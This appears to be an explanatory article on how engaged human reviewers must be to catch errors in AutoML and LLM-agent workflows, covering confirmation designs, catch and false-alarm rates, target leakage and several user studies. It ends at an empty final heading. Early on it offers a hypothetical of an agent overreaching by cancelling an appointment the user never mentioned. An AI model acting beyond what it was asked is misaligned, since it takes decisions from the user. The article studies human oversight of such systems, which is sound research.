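# Human confirmation of automated decisions in AutoML and LLM workflows: how engaged a reviewer must be to catch errors

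## What is a confirmation step, and what does it mean to be engaged in one?

Human confirmation happens at a confirmation step, where software shows a person a decision or result and waits for the person to accept, reject or change it before it takes effect. A simple example is a banking app that asks a customer to check the payee's name before a transfer. Software that builds statistical models and software that acts on a user's behalf also use confirmation steps, for larger and less familiar decisions.

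Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that makes some or all of the choices in building a machine-learning model, such as how to prepare the data, which type of model to use and which settings to give it. The term at first covered only the choice of model and settings. *Fits and Starts* (Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, 2021), an interview study of 29 data scientists, analysts and managers, uses it for automation anywhere from data preparation to the monitoring of a finished model, and notes that the tools still need a good deal of human labour. Part of that labour is confirming the tool's proposals. Suppose a shop owner uploads a customer list and the tool proposes to treat the postcode column as a number. This is a mistake, because postcodes are labels and the model would treat one being larger than another as meaningful. The proposal appears among twenty others, and one button marked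 "Next" accepts them all.

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or email. If a user asks an agent to move a meeting, it might find a free hour, draft a message to the eleven invitees and wait for the user to confirm by clicking "Send". The draft may give the wrong date. The agent may also have cancelled a clashing appointment that the user never mentioned. That would be overreach, meaning an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised. Other confirmation steps come after the work is finished. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) opens with a reviewer looking at a compact summary of an agent's code change. The tests pass, but the record may not show whether they exercised the relevant behaviour or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions.

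### Passive and active involvement

Involvement is passive when the person can let a decision through with one click, or by doing nothing, without making a judgment of their own. It is active when the person must do something that depends on the content, such as supplying a value, running a test or deciding before the suggestion appears. Both terms describe what the step requires. A conscientious user may spend ten minutes on a request that needs one click, but the step's designer cannot count on that.

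Between the two ends lies a scale, ordered by how much the person has to contribute.

| Form of confirmation | What the person must do | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice with a right to object | Nothing | The decision takes effect |
| One-click approval | Click | The process waits |
| Approval with evidence | Click, with reasons or test results in view | The process waits |
| Editing | Change or complete part of the proposal | The process waits |
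| Deciding first | Commit to an answer before seeing the suggestion | The process waits |
| Redoing the work | Produce the result independently and compare | The process waits |

Approval still counts as passive when the reviewer is shown evidence. An agent's trace, the record of its steps, reasons and screenshots, may contain everything needed to find an error, but the reviewer can approve without reading it. Editing counts as active only if the process cannot continue without the person's contribution, so a plan that the reviewer can edit, but can also accept by clicking "Continue", is still passive. Effort alone does not make a step active either. Typing "confirm" takes longer than clicking, but the reviewer types the same word whether the proposal is right or wrong.

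Cockpit designers encountered this last problem early. Billings (1991) warned in the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* that pilots resent tasks that serve only to show they are still present, and find ways around them. A task that keeps pilots involved has to matter to the flight, and they have to see why it matters.

The table orders designs by what they require of the reviewer, and a reviewer using a design further down does not necessarily find more errors. Someone who edits a draft starts from the system's answer and may polish the wording while leaving a central mistake in place. Someone who decides before seeing the suggestion can compare it with their own answer, though a hasty first answer may be worse than the suggestion. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors each design stops.

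### Levels of automation, consent and exception

The idea of grading how work is divided between person and machine goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). Its ten levels run from a human who does everything to a computer that decides everything and ignores the human. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) reproduces a version in which the computer suggests one action at level 4. At level 5, it carries out the action if the supervisor approves, as in one-click approval. At level 6, it gives the supervisor a limited time to veto the action, as in a notice with a right to object. From level 7 upwards, it acts first and informs the person afterwards, if at all.

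The levels describe who may start and stop an action, but not what the person does in between. A reviewer who reruns every test and a reviewer who clicks without reading therefore both work at level 5. Dekker and Woods similarly object that the list does not specify how the human should decide when to intervene. AutoML research has a simpler, three-mode version of this scale, which Crisan and Fiore-Gartland adopt from earlier work by Lee and colleagues: "user-driven", where the user specifies each next configuration; "cruise-control", where the user points the tool at a set of configurations to explore; and "autopilot", which is faster and less transparent.

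Aviation's distinction between management by consent and management by exception bears more directly on confirmation. Under management by consent, as Billings defines it, the automation works towards goals the pilot has set but needs the pilot's consent before each new phase of flight or critical procedure. The Airbus A320, for example, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. Under management by exception, the automation performs everything the mission needs unless the pilot objects, as when a flight management system flies a whole programmed route.

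Dekker and Woods trace management by exception to advice for factory managers from writers such as Frederick Taylor, who recommended in 1911 that an assistant go through the reports first and point out the unusual cases. In their study, air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers worked through simulated incidents in a future system where controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases. The controllers faced a double bind. Intervening early was hard to justify because there was still little evidence of trouble, while intervening late meant taking over a situation that was already deteriorating.

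Consent avoids part of this difficulty because the process stops by itself, so the person does not have to decide when to intervene. It also leaves a record that somebody acted, whereas silence under management by exception may mean that the person agreed or that nobody was there. But a person can click to consent without considering the decision. Billings favoured further work on consent, provided it was informed, and wrote that how to keep it from becoming "perfunctory" was a question for more basic research.

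### Caught errors, false alarms and escaped errors

Three terms describe how well a confirmation step works. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false alarm rate is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer rejects or changes. An escaped error is a wrong decision that passes the step and takes effect.

A reviewer with a catch rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10% might check 1,000 automated decisions, of which 50 are wrong.

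| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Correct decisions | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The reviewer stops 25 errors and lets 25 escape. The reviewer also questions 95 correct decisions, so only 25 of the 120 objections, about 21%, are right. This happens because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, and even a small rate of mistaken objections, applied to so many of them, produces a large number. In general, if *p* is the share of wrong decisions, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of objections that are right is

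*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With the same reviewer and only 5 wrong decisions in 1,000, that share falls to about one in forty.

False alarms waste time and can also introduce errors, because a reviewer may replace a correct decision with a wrong one. A step with a respectable catch rate can therefore leave the output little better than before. The catch rate has to be read together with the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who decided by coin toss would also have a catch rate of 50%, but with 475 false alarms.

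Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches errors. A reviewer who approves all 1,000 decisions without reading them is right on 950 and catches none of the 50 errors, yet scores higher than the reviewer in the table, who is right on 880.

### Why experiments plant errors

An organisation cannot work out its reviewers' catch rate from ordinary work. It can count the errors they caught but not the ones they missed, because a missed error looks like a correct decision until something goes wrong. If reviewers catch ten errors in a month, there may have been ten errors in total or a hundred.

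A planted-error experiment measures how often reviewers catch errors. The experimenter puts known errors into otherwise correct material, gives it to reviewers without saying which items are wrong, and records which items they accept and which they challenge. The catch rate is the number of planted errors caught divided by the number shown. The false alarm rate is the share of unaltered items that reviewers challenge, provided someone has verified that those items are correct.

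Planting errors also solves the problem of having too few real ones to measure detection reliably. In a discussion of how to check automated graders, Jarmak gives the example of a batch of 1,000 items with 20 defects. An ordinary sample of 100 will contain about two, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A set of 80 items that includes 40 planted errors gives a much steadier figure. However, the share of objections that are right does not carry over to real work, because the mix is artificial. The reviewer from the table would raise 24 objections to those 80 items, and 20 of them (83%) would be right. In real work with 5% errors, the figure returns to 21%. The catch rate transfers only if the planted errors resemble real ones and reviewers look no harder than usual.

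In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction contained incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the proposed action. They were most likely to miss the second kind of conflict when the automation did more than they expected. The process could not proceed without the pilots' consent, but this requirement did not ensure that their consent was informed.

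By contrast, *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, most often because pilots wanted control. Under high time pressure and heavy workload, their preference shifted towards management by exception. The pilots may well have been right that consent gave them more control, but someone who can refuse an action may still fail to recognise when they should. A questionnaire about preference or satisfaction measures only how people regard the arrangement.

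Trust and confidence have a similar weakness as measures. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland describe an experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues in which interacting with a machine-learning model lowered people's confidence in it, even when their guidance had made it more accurate. Judged by a confidence survey, those interactions would have looked like failures.

Approval rates cannot distinguish a good reviewer from a useless one, although they look more objective. Of the 1,000 decisions above, a perfect reviewer approves 950 and rejects the 50 that are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 50 at random has the same 95% approval rate but misses an average of 47.5 errors.

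### Attention, knowledge and power

A low catch rate does not show why errors escape. The reviewer may not have looked, may have looked without understanding, or may have understood but been unable to stop the process. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) recounts an accident in which attention was not enough. In April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The automation trimmed the aircraft to climb while the pilots tried to continue down. They noticed that something was wrong, but did not know which mode was active or that they had to disengage the autopilot. The design at that time also did not let them overrule the autopilot by pushing on the controls. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

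Attention means taking in the relevant information, not just having it on the screen. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the display page showing evidence of an error still missed it among a clutter of similar-looking numbers. Habit also reduces attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself, and approval fatigue is the decline in attention when requests are frequent and nearly always harmless.

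A reviewer needs knowledge to tell a wrong proposal from a right one. On the Boeing 757, changing the landing runway in the flight computer also deleted the altitude restrictions already entered for the descent, and pilots who did not expect the deletion often did not check for it. Similarly, a user who has never heard that software can misread postcodes may not check for that error on the AutoML screen, however carefully they read it. A second reviewer does not necessarily help. Olson reports that a second crew member who confirms inputs catches relatively few errors, because both pilots share much the same picture of the situation. He argues that reviewers who cannot assess a machine's actions will tend either to accept them blindly, which gives a low catch rate, or to interfere with correct ones, which gives a high false alarm rate.

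Power is the ability to make an objection take effect. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where the action can go ahead even if the reviewer rejects it, from an effective gate, where the reviewer's decision controls what the system can do next. But a working reject button may not be enough. Olson considers a person's authority limited when overriding the system takes more effort than they can spare. In a survey of pilots he cites, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation were about difficulty reprogramming it, and the rest were about difficulty taking manual control. Someone who finds a flaw in an agent's forty-page report an hour before the deadline has the right to reject it but may have no practical alternative to sending it.

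## Which decisions do AutoML tools make, and which do they ask users to confirm?

AutoML tools make a sequence of decisions and prompt users to confirm only some of them. AutoGluon, an open-source tool introduced by Erickson, Mueller and colleagues (2020), needs only a line of code that names a data file and the column to predict. It then prepares the data, identifies the type of prediction problem, infers the column types, divides the rows between training and validation, and fits a range of models. Tools with a graphical interface tend to pause at a few points, such as a list of column types or a ranking of finished models, until the user clicks a button to continue.

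Suppose a telephone company wants to predict which customers will cancel in the coming year. It uploads a table of 10,000 customers from last year, 2,000 of whom cancelled. The columns include postcode, contract type, monthly bill, number of support calls and a "closing code" from 1 to 9. When a customer leaves, staff enter the closing code to record the reason, so it is blank for everyone who stayed.

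### The decisions in order

An AutoML tool first decides what type of value each column holds, because the type determines how it will process the column. *Amazon SageMaker Autopilot* (2020) describes a tool that infers the type from features such as text length and the number of numeric and missing values. When a column is ambiguous, this tool can assign it several types and try processing it in different ways, so it does not have to ask the user.

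A typical error is to read category codes as quantities, as with the shop owner's postcodes. *Improving Feature Type Inference Accuracy of TFDV with SortingHat* (Shah, Yang and Kumar, 2020) found that TensorFlow Data Validation, a Google tool, classed many whole-number categories, including ZIP codes, as numeric. The closing codes could be misread in the same way. Standard type detection also handles columns with mixed contents badly, according to *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026), which gives the examples of a column in which some numbers are text and of −1 or 99 standing for a missing value. To spot such errors, the user has to know what the values stand for, which a data file rarely records.

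In *ptype-cat* (2021), four automatic methods assigned the right type to between 79% and 93% of columns. That is an average of about one to four errors on a screen of 20 columns. Even at 93%, all 20 types would be right only about 23% of the time (0.93²⁰), assuming errors are independent. The less accurate methods also scored each type as either 0 or 1, so a confirmation screen built on them could not highlight the doubtful columns.

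Shah, Lacanlale and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking Feature Type Inference for AutoML Platforms*, used machine learning to recognise column types. Their approach was on average 14%, and up to 38%, more accurate than prominent industrial tools. It also did better than those tools for 47 of the 60 prediction models they built on the inferred types. A wrong type therefore often, but not always, harms the final model. The figures date from 2021, and products have changed since.

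The user normally chooses the target, the column to predict. The tool infers the kind of problem and often selects the metric used to compare models. A poor metric can make a useless model look good. On the telephone company's data, a model that predicts that nobody will cancel is 80% accurate. Precision, the share of predicted cancellations that are right, can mislead too. A model that correctly names 20 customers who cancel but misses the other 1,980 has perfect precision. Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in The Wild*, interviewed a data scientist who remembered a platform that gave precision as its only metric for classification. To notice a bad metric, the user has to know what the company will do with the predictions and what each kind of mistake costs.

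AutoML tools handle missing values by filling in a typical value or treating "missing" as its own category. The right choice depends on why the value is missing. A missing bill may be a clerical error, but a missing closing code, which records why a customer left, usually means that the customer stayed. Filling in a typical code would wrongly record a reason for leaving for 8,000 customers who stayed. *Whither AutoML?* (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), an interview study of 16 AutoML users, reports that most tools could fill in missing values, but users still had to choose the method from context.

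The tool estimates how well a model will do on new cases by training it on some of the rows and testing it on the rest, the validation set. A random split makes the estimate too favourable if related rows, such as two accounts from one household, land on both sides, or if the model trains on events later than those it has to predict. The user has to know how the rows are related and when each event happened. One data scientist in Xin and colleagues' study, who worked in travel technology, built test sets for time-ordered data by hand.

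The tool may also construct new columns, or features, from existing ones. *A Survey of Evaluating AutoML and Automated Feature Engineering* lists FeatureTools, Autofeat and TSFresh as software that does this. From the telephone company's records, such software might compute the number of days since the last contact. For former customers, the count would start from the call in which they cancelled. The column's name would look harmless, so the user would have to trace the column back to its sources to see the problem.

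Finally, the tool searches through model types and settings, ranks the results by validation score and recommends the best. This search can produce needlessly complex models. A biomedical researcher told Xin and colleagues that a tool had built a very complicated pipeline for a regression problem, and that restricting the tool to one simple kind of model worked better. The user can find that kind of fault by comparing scores. But if the validation score is misleading, the user has to know whether the validation data resemble the cases on which the company will use the model.

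### Target leakage

Target leakage occurs when the training data contain information about the outcome, such as the closing code, that will not be available when the model makes its prediction. Suppose staff entered the code for 1,800 of the 2,000 customers who cancelled and forgot to enter it for the other 200.

| | Cancelled | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing code present | 1,800 | 0 | 1,800 |
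| Closing code blank | 200 | 8,000 | 8,200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

A model that predicts cancellation whenever a code is present correctly classifies 1,800 leavers and 8,000 stayers, or 98% of all customers. The validation rows come from the same table and contain the same codes, so the validation score is also about 98%. If the best model without the column reaches 85%, the tool will rank the leaking model first.

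But the company wants to use the model on current customers, none of whom has a closing code yet. The model will predict that they all stay. If 20% leave again, its accuracy is 80% and it finds none of the leavers. The company could have avoided the error by rebuilding the table as it stood at the start of last year, before any of the customers in it had cancelled.

A one-click confirmation screen makes this error look like success. Leakage raises the score, whereas many other faults in data preparation lower it and so give the user a reason to look further. The more completely a column reveals the answer, the better the result looks. If the screen shows "Best model: 98% accuracy" above a button marked "Deploy", the user sees nothing to object to. Knowing when staff fill in the closing code would reveal the error, but neither the score nor the file contains that information.

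Automatic warnings may catch only extreme cases. A data scientist told Xin and colleagues that AutoML detected target leakage only at something like "a 99.99% correlation to the target label". In the table above, the correlation between having a closing code and cancelling is 0.94, so such a tool would give no warning. A lower threshold would catch this column but might also flag legitimate predictors. *bioLeak* (2026) presents a software package for biomedical research with scans for target leakage. Its planned extensions include coverage of leakage from external knowledge and better calibration for leaks that involve several columns.

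Experts make such mistakes too. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan's count of 648 published papers with data leakage across 30 scientific fields. The count leaves out how many papers were sound, so it is not an error rate.

### What each design asks of the user

In 2019, Lee and colleagues distinguished three modes (user-driven, cruise-control and autopilot) by how much of the search the user directs. AutoGluon's single call is close to autopilot, where the tool by default makes every decision after the user chooses the target. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland thought that the systems of 2021 swung between autopilot and user-driven, and that most automation should aim for cruise-control. But even a user who closely steers the choice of models can leave the closing code in the table.

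*ATMSeer* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2019) is a cruise-control design. While the search runs, it shows every model tried so far, grouped by algorithm and settings. The user can pause the search, drop an algorithm, narrow the range of a setting, extend the budget and choose the final model. In one case study, an expert raised the best score from 0.887 to 0.922 by concentrating the search on one algorithm and then on part of one setting's range. None of 20 unattended runs on the same data reached 0.92. The case study covered only one expert and one synthetic dataset, but it suggests that steering can improve a search.

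Steering towards a higher validation score does not protect against leakage. If the table includes the closing code, the same skill would lead the user to the model that uses that code most effectively. Wang and colleagues also tested ATMSeer on 13 graduate students, who correctly answered 99 of 104 factual questions about its charts. Eleven of them were confident in the model they had selected. The questions covered algorithms and settings, and the participants did not inspect the data preparation.

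*XAutoML* (Zöller, Titov and colleagues, 2022) presents a visual tool for understanding and validating AutoML results. Inspecting which columns a model relies on can help users find leakage. Most of the hosted tools in Xin and colleagues' study displayed this as a measure called feature importance. For a model built on the telephone company's table, the closing code would appear at the top. A user who knows when staff enter the code would see the error at once, but a user who doesn't might find it natural that a closing code predicts closing.

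*CoAutoML* (Starkova and Howley, 2026) describes a tool that asks novices about their data before it trains a model. The user uploads a file, and an LLM writes two or three assumptions about each column, which the user can accept, edit or delete. The user then enters at least two test cases, each with the expected answer. The software uses these to derive the target, the metric and the kind of problem, and asks the user to confirm them. After training, it shows the predicted and expected answers side by side. Preparation methods and model types are accepted by default, with details in an "Advanced" tab.

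Starkova and Howley tested the tool with 16 people, 13 of whom had little or no coding experience. Before using it, none of them could correctly specify an evaluation metric. With it, they trained a first model in a median of under ten minutes. Four tended to skip the assumptions, which did no harm because the datasets were easy to understand without them, and few participants entered more than the required two test cases. One of the three participants with coding experience set the tool up to predict a numerical exam score when the task was to predict a letter grade, and the confirmation step did not catch the mistake. Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in doing such tasks with the tool at a median of 6 out of 7.

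The assumptions give the user a real chance to catch the closing code, because the user has to state, or at least agree to, what the column means. The test cases might not help, because a user who copies in a former customer's record, including the closing code, will get the right prediction and take it as proof that the model works. The test exposes the leak only if the user leaves the code blank, as it would be for a current customer.

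LLM agents can write the whole pipeline. The agent in *MLE-STAR* (2025) writes Python scripts for machine-learning tasks. Before running them, it sends the data-preparation code to an LLM-based leakage checker, which corrects any faults it finds. Another checker revises scripts that leave out some of the provided data. Both checks run without the user, who by default approves only the result. The leakage checker looks for faults that are visible in the code, such as using test data while preparing the training data. Leakage from a column such as the closing code is harder to detect, because code that reads that column looks the same as code that reads the monthly bill. An LLM might flag the column because of its name, but a name like "status_2" would reveal little.

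*A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* argues that LLMs now generate pipelines faster than any human can review them, and proposes software that blocks steps that leak data. This protects users who never look at the code, but only against the kinds of leakage its rules cover. An earlier program it discusses detects three kinds with 92.9% accuracy: overlap between training and test data, repeated use of the test data, and preparation steps that pass information between training and test data. All three concern how the code handles the data, whereas the closing-code error comes from what a column means.

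### How practitioners divided the work before LLM agents

The main interview studies date from 2019 to 2022, so they cover an earlier generation of tools. Their samples were small and recruited largely through personal contacts. The participants described their own habits and may have acted differently under pressure.

The 29 people in Crisan and Fiore-Gartland's study described three uses for AutoML: speeding up routine work, making quick prototypes, and letting people without technical training build models. The last use worried many of them. One feared that such users would "make horrific mistakes and not realize they've made them", and another wanted to restrict AutoML to data scientists. Only eight of the 29 were actively using AutoML, so some of these fears were predictions.

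Participants in Xin and colleagues' study spent about half their time preparing data and did roughly 80% of the preparation tasks by hand. They mostly let the tool tune settings and select models. For critical projects, six of the 16 went back to building models manually. Transparency alone was not enough for them. One researcher gave a tool the top mark for transparency, yet would not put its models into production without hands-on experience of how they worked.

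Many participants also built models by hand to check the automated results. This is active involvement, but whether it exposes leakage depends on where the data come from. A manual model trained on the telephone company's table would also score about 98%, so the agreement would be falsely reassuring. An analyst who rebuilt the table from the original records would have to ask when each value became known. The data scientist who complained about the 99.99% threshold took a similar precaution by structuring the data by hand before giving it to the tool.

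People differed in how much they wanted to decide. The 2021 survey *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* found nothing in users' needs that justified automating the whole process. *Position* (2024), in which Lindauer and colleagues call for more human-centred AutoML, describes experts who like to stay in control but gladly hand over repetitive work such as tuning settings. Researchers who develop new methods nearly always need full control.

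The 19 users whom Sun and colleagues interviewed in 2022 often gave AutoML only part of a task, and some avoided it altogether in fields such as healthcare. An engineer in finance said her company ran its existing credit-scoring model and the AutoML model on the same cases, and treated a large difference between the scores as a sign of possible trouble. If the telephone company had an older model that did not use the closing code, running both models on current customers would show that the new one predicted almost no cancellations.

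## Do data scientists catch the mistakes of AutoML and AI analysis tools?

Data scientists and analysts catch many mistakes in automated work, but they also accept flawed results after checking them. There is little evidence on how often each happens. The main experiments had between 15 and 30 participants, and none measured how often people caught errors at an AutoML confirmation screen. They measured related things, such as whether people completed a task correctly, how accurate their models were and how confident they felt. These measures can conflict.

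### Errors that AutoDS prevented

In *AutoDS*, Wang, Andres and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 30 professional data scientists at a multinational technology company to two groups of 15. Everyone had up to 30 minutes to build a model that predicts heart disease from the records of 303 patients. One group wrote Python code in a notebook. The other used AutoDS, an AutoML tool that suggests the kind of prediction problem for the user to approve or adjust, then prepares the data, trains up to eight models and ranks them.

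Seven of the 15 notebook users made at least one error, compared with none of the 15 AutoDS users. If the tool made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The AutoDS users' final models also scored higher, with a ROC AUC of 0.919 against 0.899. ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks patients with the disease above patients without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random. The score comparison leaves out the seven notebook users who made errors, because their scores were not valid.

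However, people made these errors themselves rather than failing to catch them in a tool's work. Some notebook users forgot to hold back data for testing, which made their models look much better than they were. Others reported a different metric from the one in the instructions. AutoDS splits the data and calculates the metric automatically, so its users had little chance to make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues did not plant errors in the tool's proposals, so a user who approved every suggestion without reading it would also have counted as error-free.

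The AutoDS users did spend time on review, including an average of 9.7 minutes on the ranking of models. Seven of them edited the code the tool generated. Of these, two improved the score, two submitted slightly worse models and three abandoned their changes. Seven of the 15 also chose a model that was not top of the ranking, some after working on another model first. That was not necessarily a mistake, since small differences in score may be noise with so few patients.

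Wang and colleagues found that people who spent longer examining the ranking and details of the models ended up with better models. This is weak evidence for active review because the analysis used eleven factors to explain the scores of 15 people. With so many factors and so few people, a statistical model can fit the data closely by chance.

AutoDS users produced better models than notebook users but were less confident in them. They rated their confidence in deploying their final model at 2.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for notebook users. One AutoDS user was unsure about the features the tool had created. Such doubt may prompt someone to look more closely, but it does not help them determine whether anything is wrong.

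### Checking an analysis that an AI wrote

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) observed how 22 analysts at a large software company checked finished analyses. The analyses came from Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that answers questions about a dataset by writing and running code. Eight of the ten tasks contained errors the tool had actually made, and two were correct. Participants could read the AI's explanation and code, and sort and filter the data tables from each stage of the calculation, but they could not ask the AI further questions. A practice task with an error had already alerted them that the answers might be wrong.

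The analysts usually began by asking what procedure the AI had followed. Once they noticed a possible problem, they often checked the data to see whether the result made sense. In one task, the AI had to list the five top-rated Nivea products but left out everything sold under the brand "Nivea Men". An analyst who suspected this filtered the original table by brand and looked up individual products.

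Gu and colleagues list the steps of all 52 checks, so readers can count how often analysts noticed a possible problem. They do not report how many final verdicts were right.

| | Noticed a possible problem | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed analysis | 28 | 11 | 39 |
| Correct analysis | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Total | 34 | 18 | 52 |

Analysts noticed something suspicious in 72% of the checks on flawed analyses and 46% of the checks on correct ones. These are not catch and false alarm rates, because an analyst might have noticed the wrong thing, dismissed a justified concern, or reached a verdict without a separate moment of noticing. But the figures do suggest that suspicion alone is weak evidence of an error. Of the 34 checks that raised a suspicion, 82% were on flawed analyses, compared with 75% of all checks.

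Some careful checks failed because they were not independent of the AI's work. One task was to find how many items bought in November had been returned. The AI added up the units when it should have counted distinct products. One participant looked at the original data, but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like. That expected result contained the same mistake, so the participant accepted the answer when the table matched. Another participant was at first sceptical of an incorrect result about flights, but decided that it "looked more or less correct" after comparing the AI's explanation and code with the data.

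Quick checks on the data can also miss errors. In a task about the languages of television shows, one analyst said it would be reassuring if the percentages added up to 100. The AI had calculated them in the wrong direction, so they added up to 100 across languages instead of across genres. The check would expose the error only if the analyst added across genres.

Gu and colleagues observed that participants often found errors faster when the AI stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, the AI's explanation stated the assumption that a column called "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year. The column was only a marker, and analysts could check this specific claim against the table. This supports the idea behind CoAutoML, which asks users to confirm what each column means. However, Gu and colleagues did not vary the assumptions while keeping the task the same, so some of these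 errors may have been easier to find.

### More control, but no clear gain in correctness

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, tested whether people do better when they can step in earlier. Their 18 participants were proficient Python programmers who regularly analysed data. Each used three LLM-based systems, with two tasks on each:

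- The conversational system solved the whole task at once and then accepted follow-up messages.
- The stepwise system stopped after each step and showed its assumptions and code, both of which the user could edit.
- The phasewise system showed its assumptions for the whole task, then a plan, then the code, and the user could edit each of them.

The researchers altered the tasks and data until all three systems failed on all ten trial runs. One task was to find the five films with the highest return on investment in a table with badly formatted budgets and missing revenues. Participants knew they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes. When they said a task was finished, the experimenter checked the answer and gave a hint if an error remained.

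Across 108 attempts, participants declared a task finished with errors remaining 31 times.

| | Conversational | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Hints needed for remaining errors | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks not completed | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Neither the difference in hints nor the difference in completion time was statistically significant. With only 18 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the stepwise system. But the unfinished tasks showed the opposite pattern to the hints, and adding the two gives totals of 14, 12 and 12, though these may count the same attempt twice.

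This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring how often people miss errors, because every task had known faults and an experimenter checked each answer. It is not an exact miss rate, because each task had two possible faults and one attempt could require two hints. Participants also knew that the experimenter would check their answers, so they may have looked more carefully than people do at work.

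Participants did report significantly more control with the stepwise and phasewise systems than with the conversational one, and found verification easier. Being able to edit the assumptions made one participant more critical of them, whereas with the conversational system the same person would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". Another participant felt less need to validate the result after inspecting every step. Involvement can therefore encourage checking at one point and discourage it at another, which may help explain why the overall results were so similar.

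The two editable systems also made some corrections hard to apply. The LLM sometimes ignored an edited assumption when it generated the code, and changing an early step erased edits to later ones. Some participants avoided making corrections for this reason. Kazemitabaar and colleagues measured how much control people felt they had and left measuring their actual control to future work.

### Warnings and repairs in MUSE

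A user has much more to check when an LLM agent builds a whole model than when it does a single calculation. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested software that follows such an agent while it works, summarises each stage and warns the user about suspicious steps. They divided 15 people from various academic fields into three groups of five. Everyone had 30 minutes for each of two prediction tasks, such as forecasting delivery times or finding customers likely to cancel.

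One group saw the agent's raw logs. A second used an interface modelled on DiLLS, an earlier tool that summarises what an agent has done. The researchers added warnings to this interface. The third group used MUSE. The experimenters counted a task as successful only if they found no mistakes in how the agent had prepared the data or chosen, trained and evaluated the model.

| | Raw logs | DiLLS | MUSE |
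|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Code, tool calls and messages | Summaries in three layers | Summaries in five layers |
| Warnings | None | Yes | Yes, from the same detection method |
| Repairs | By writing messages to the agent | By hand, often in an external editor | Buttons for verifying or revising a step, with suggested fixes |
| Successful tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Mean time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
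| Mean confidence (out of 7) | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

The experiment cannot show whether the rise from 50% to 90% came from the warnings or from the more readable summaries that the DiLLS and MUSE groups also had. The groups were very small, and three people accounted for all five failures with raw logs. All seven failures in the study came in sessions that ran to the 30-minute limit, so those participants may have run out of time to get a working model rather than accepted a faulty one.

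The repair tools did make people respond to more warnings. The software raised 39 warnings in the DiLLS group, where participants fixed an average of 0.8, and 36 in the MUSE group, where they fixed an average of 2.8. Yet both groups succeeded on nine tasks out of ten, so many of the warnings that the DiLLS group left alone must have concerned things the experimenters did not count as mistakes.

Participants were most likely to act on warnings about validation, such as one that the agent had tested a model on only one split of the data. These led to seven requests for revision. Warnings about the meaning or structure of the data led to only two revisions and one question. Chen and colleagues suggest that users act when a warning has an obvious fix, and tend to leave it unresolved when it requires knowledge of the subject. This tendency would be a serious problem with an error like the telephone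 company's closing code.

However, ignoring a warning can be the right decision. The most common type, 56% of the total, appeared when the code used a column without first checking that it existed. If the code then ran without trouble, the column was there. The warning about a single split concerned a method that the researchers had told the agent to use. Acting on it may well have improved the evaluation, but it did not mean that the user had caught a mistake by the agent. The number of warnings fixed shows how responsive people were, but it is weak evidence of how many errors they caught.

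### Why task success is not a catch rate

Like overall accuracy, a high success rate may only mean that there were few errors to catch. Suppose an agent working alone would get a share *p* of tasks wrong, and the user finds and repairs a share *c* of those. If the user never spoils a correct result, the share of tasks that succeed is

1 − *p*(1 − *c*).

A 90% success rate could come from an agent that is wrong on 10% of tasks and a user who catches none of the errors, or from an agent that is wrong on half of the tasks and a user who repairs four in five of the errors. To tell these cases apart, Chen and colleagues would have needed runs in which the agent worked alone.

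Chen and colleagues describe three participants who largely trusted the agent, eight who checked selectively and four who examined its work in detail. In the published results, the three trusting participants succeeded on five of their six tasks, and the four careful ones on seven of eight. Someone can therefore do well on this measure while checking very little, although the sample is far too small to conclude that checking makes no difference.

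Confidence is not a reliable sign of success. The DiLLS group was the least confident of the three but succeeded on nearly twice as many tasks as the raw-log group.

### What an automated checker adds

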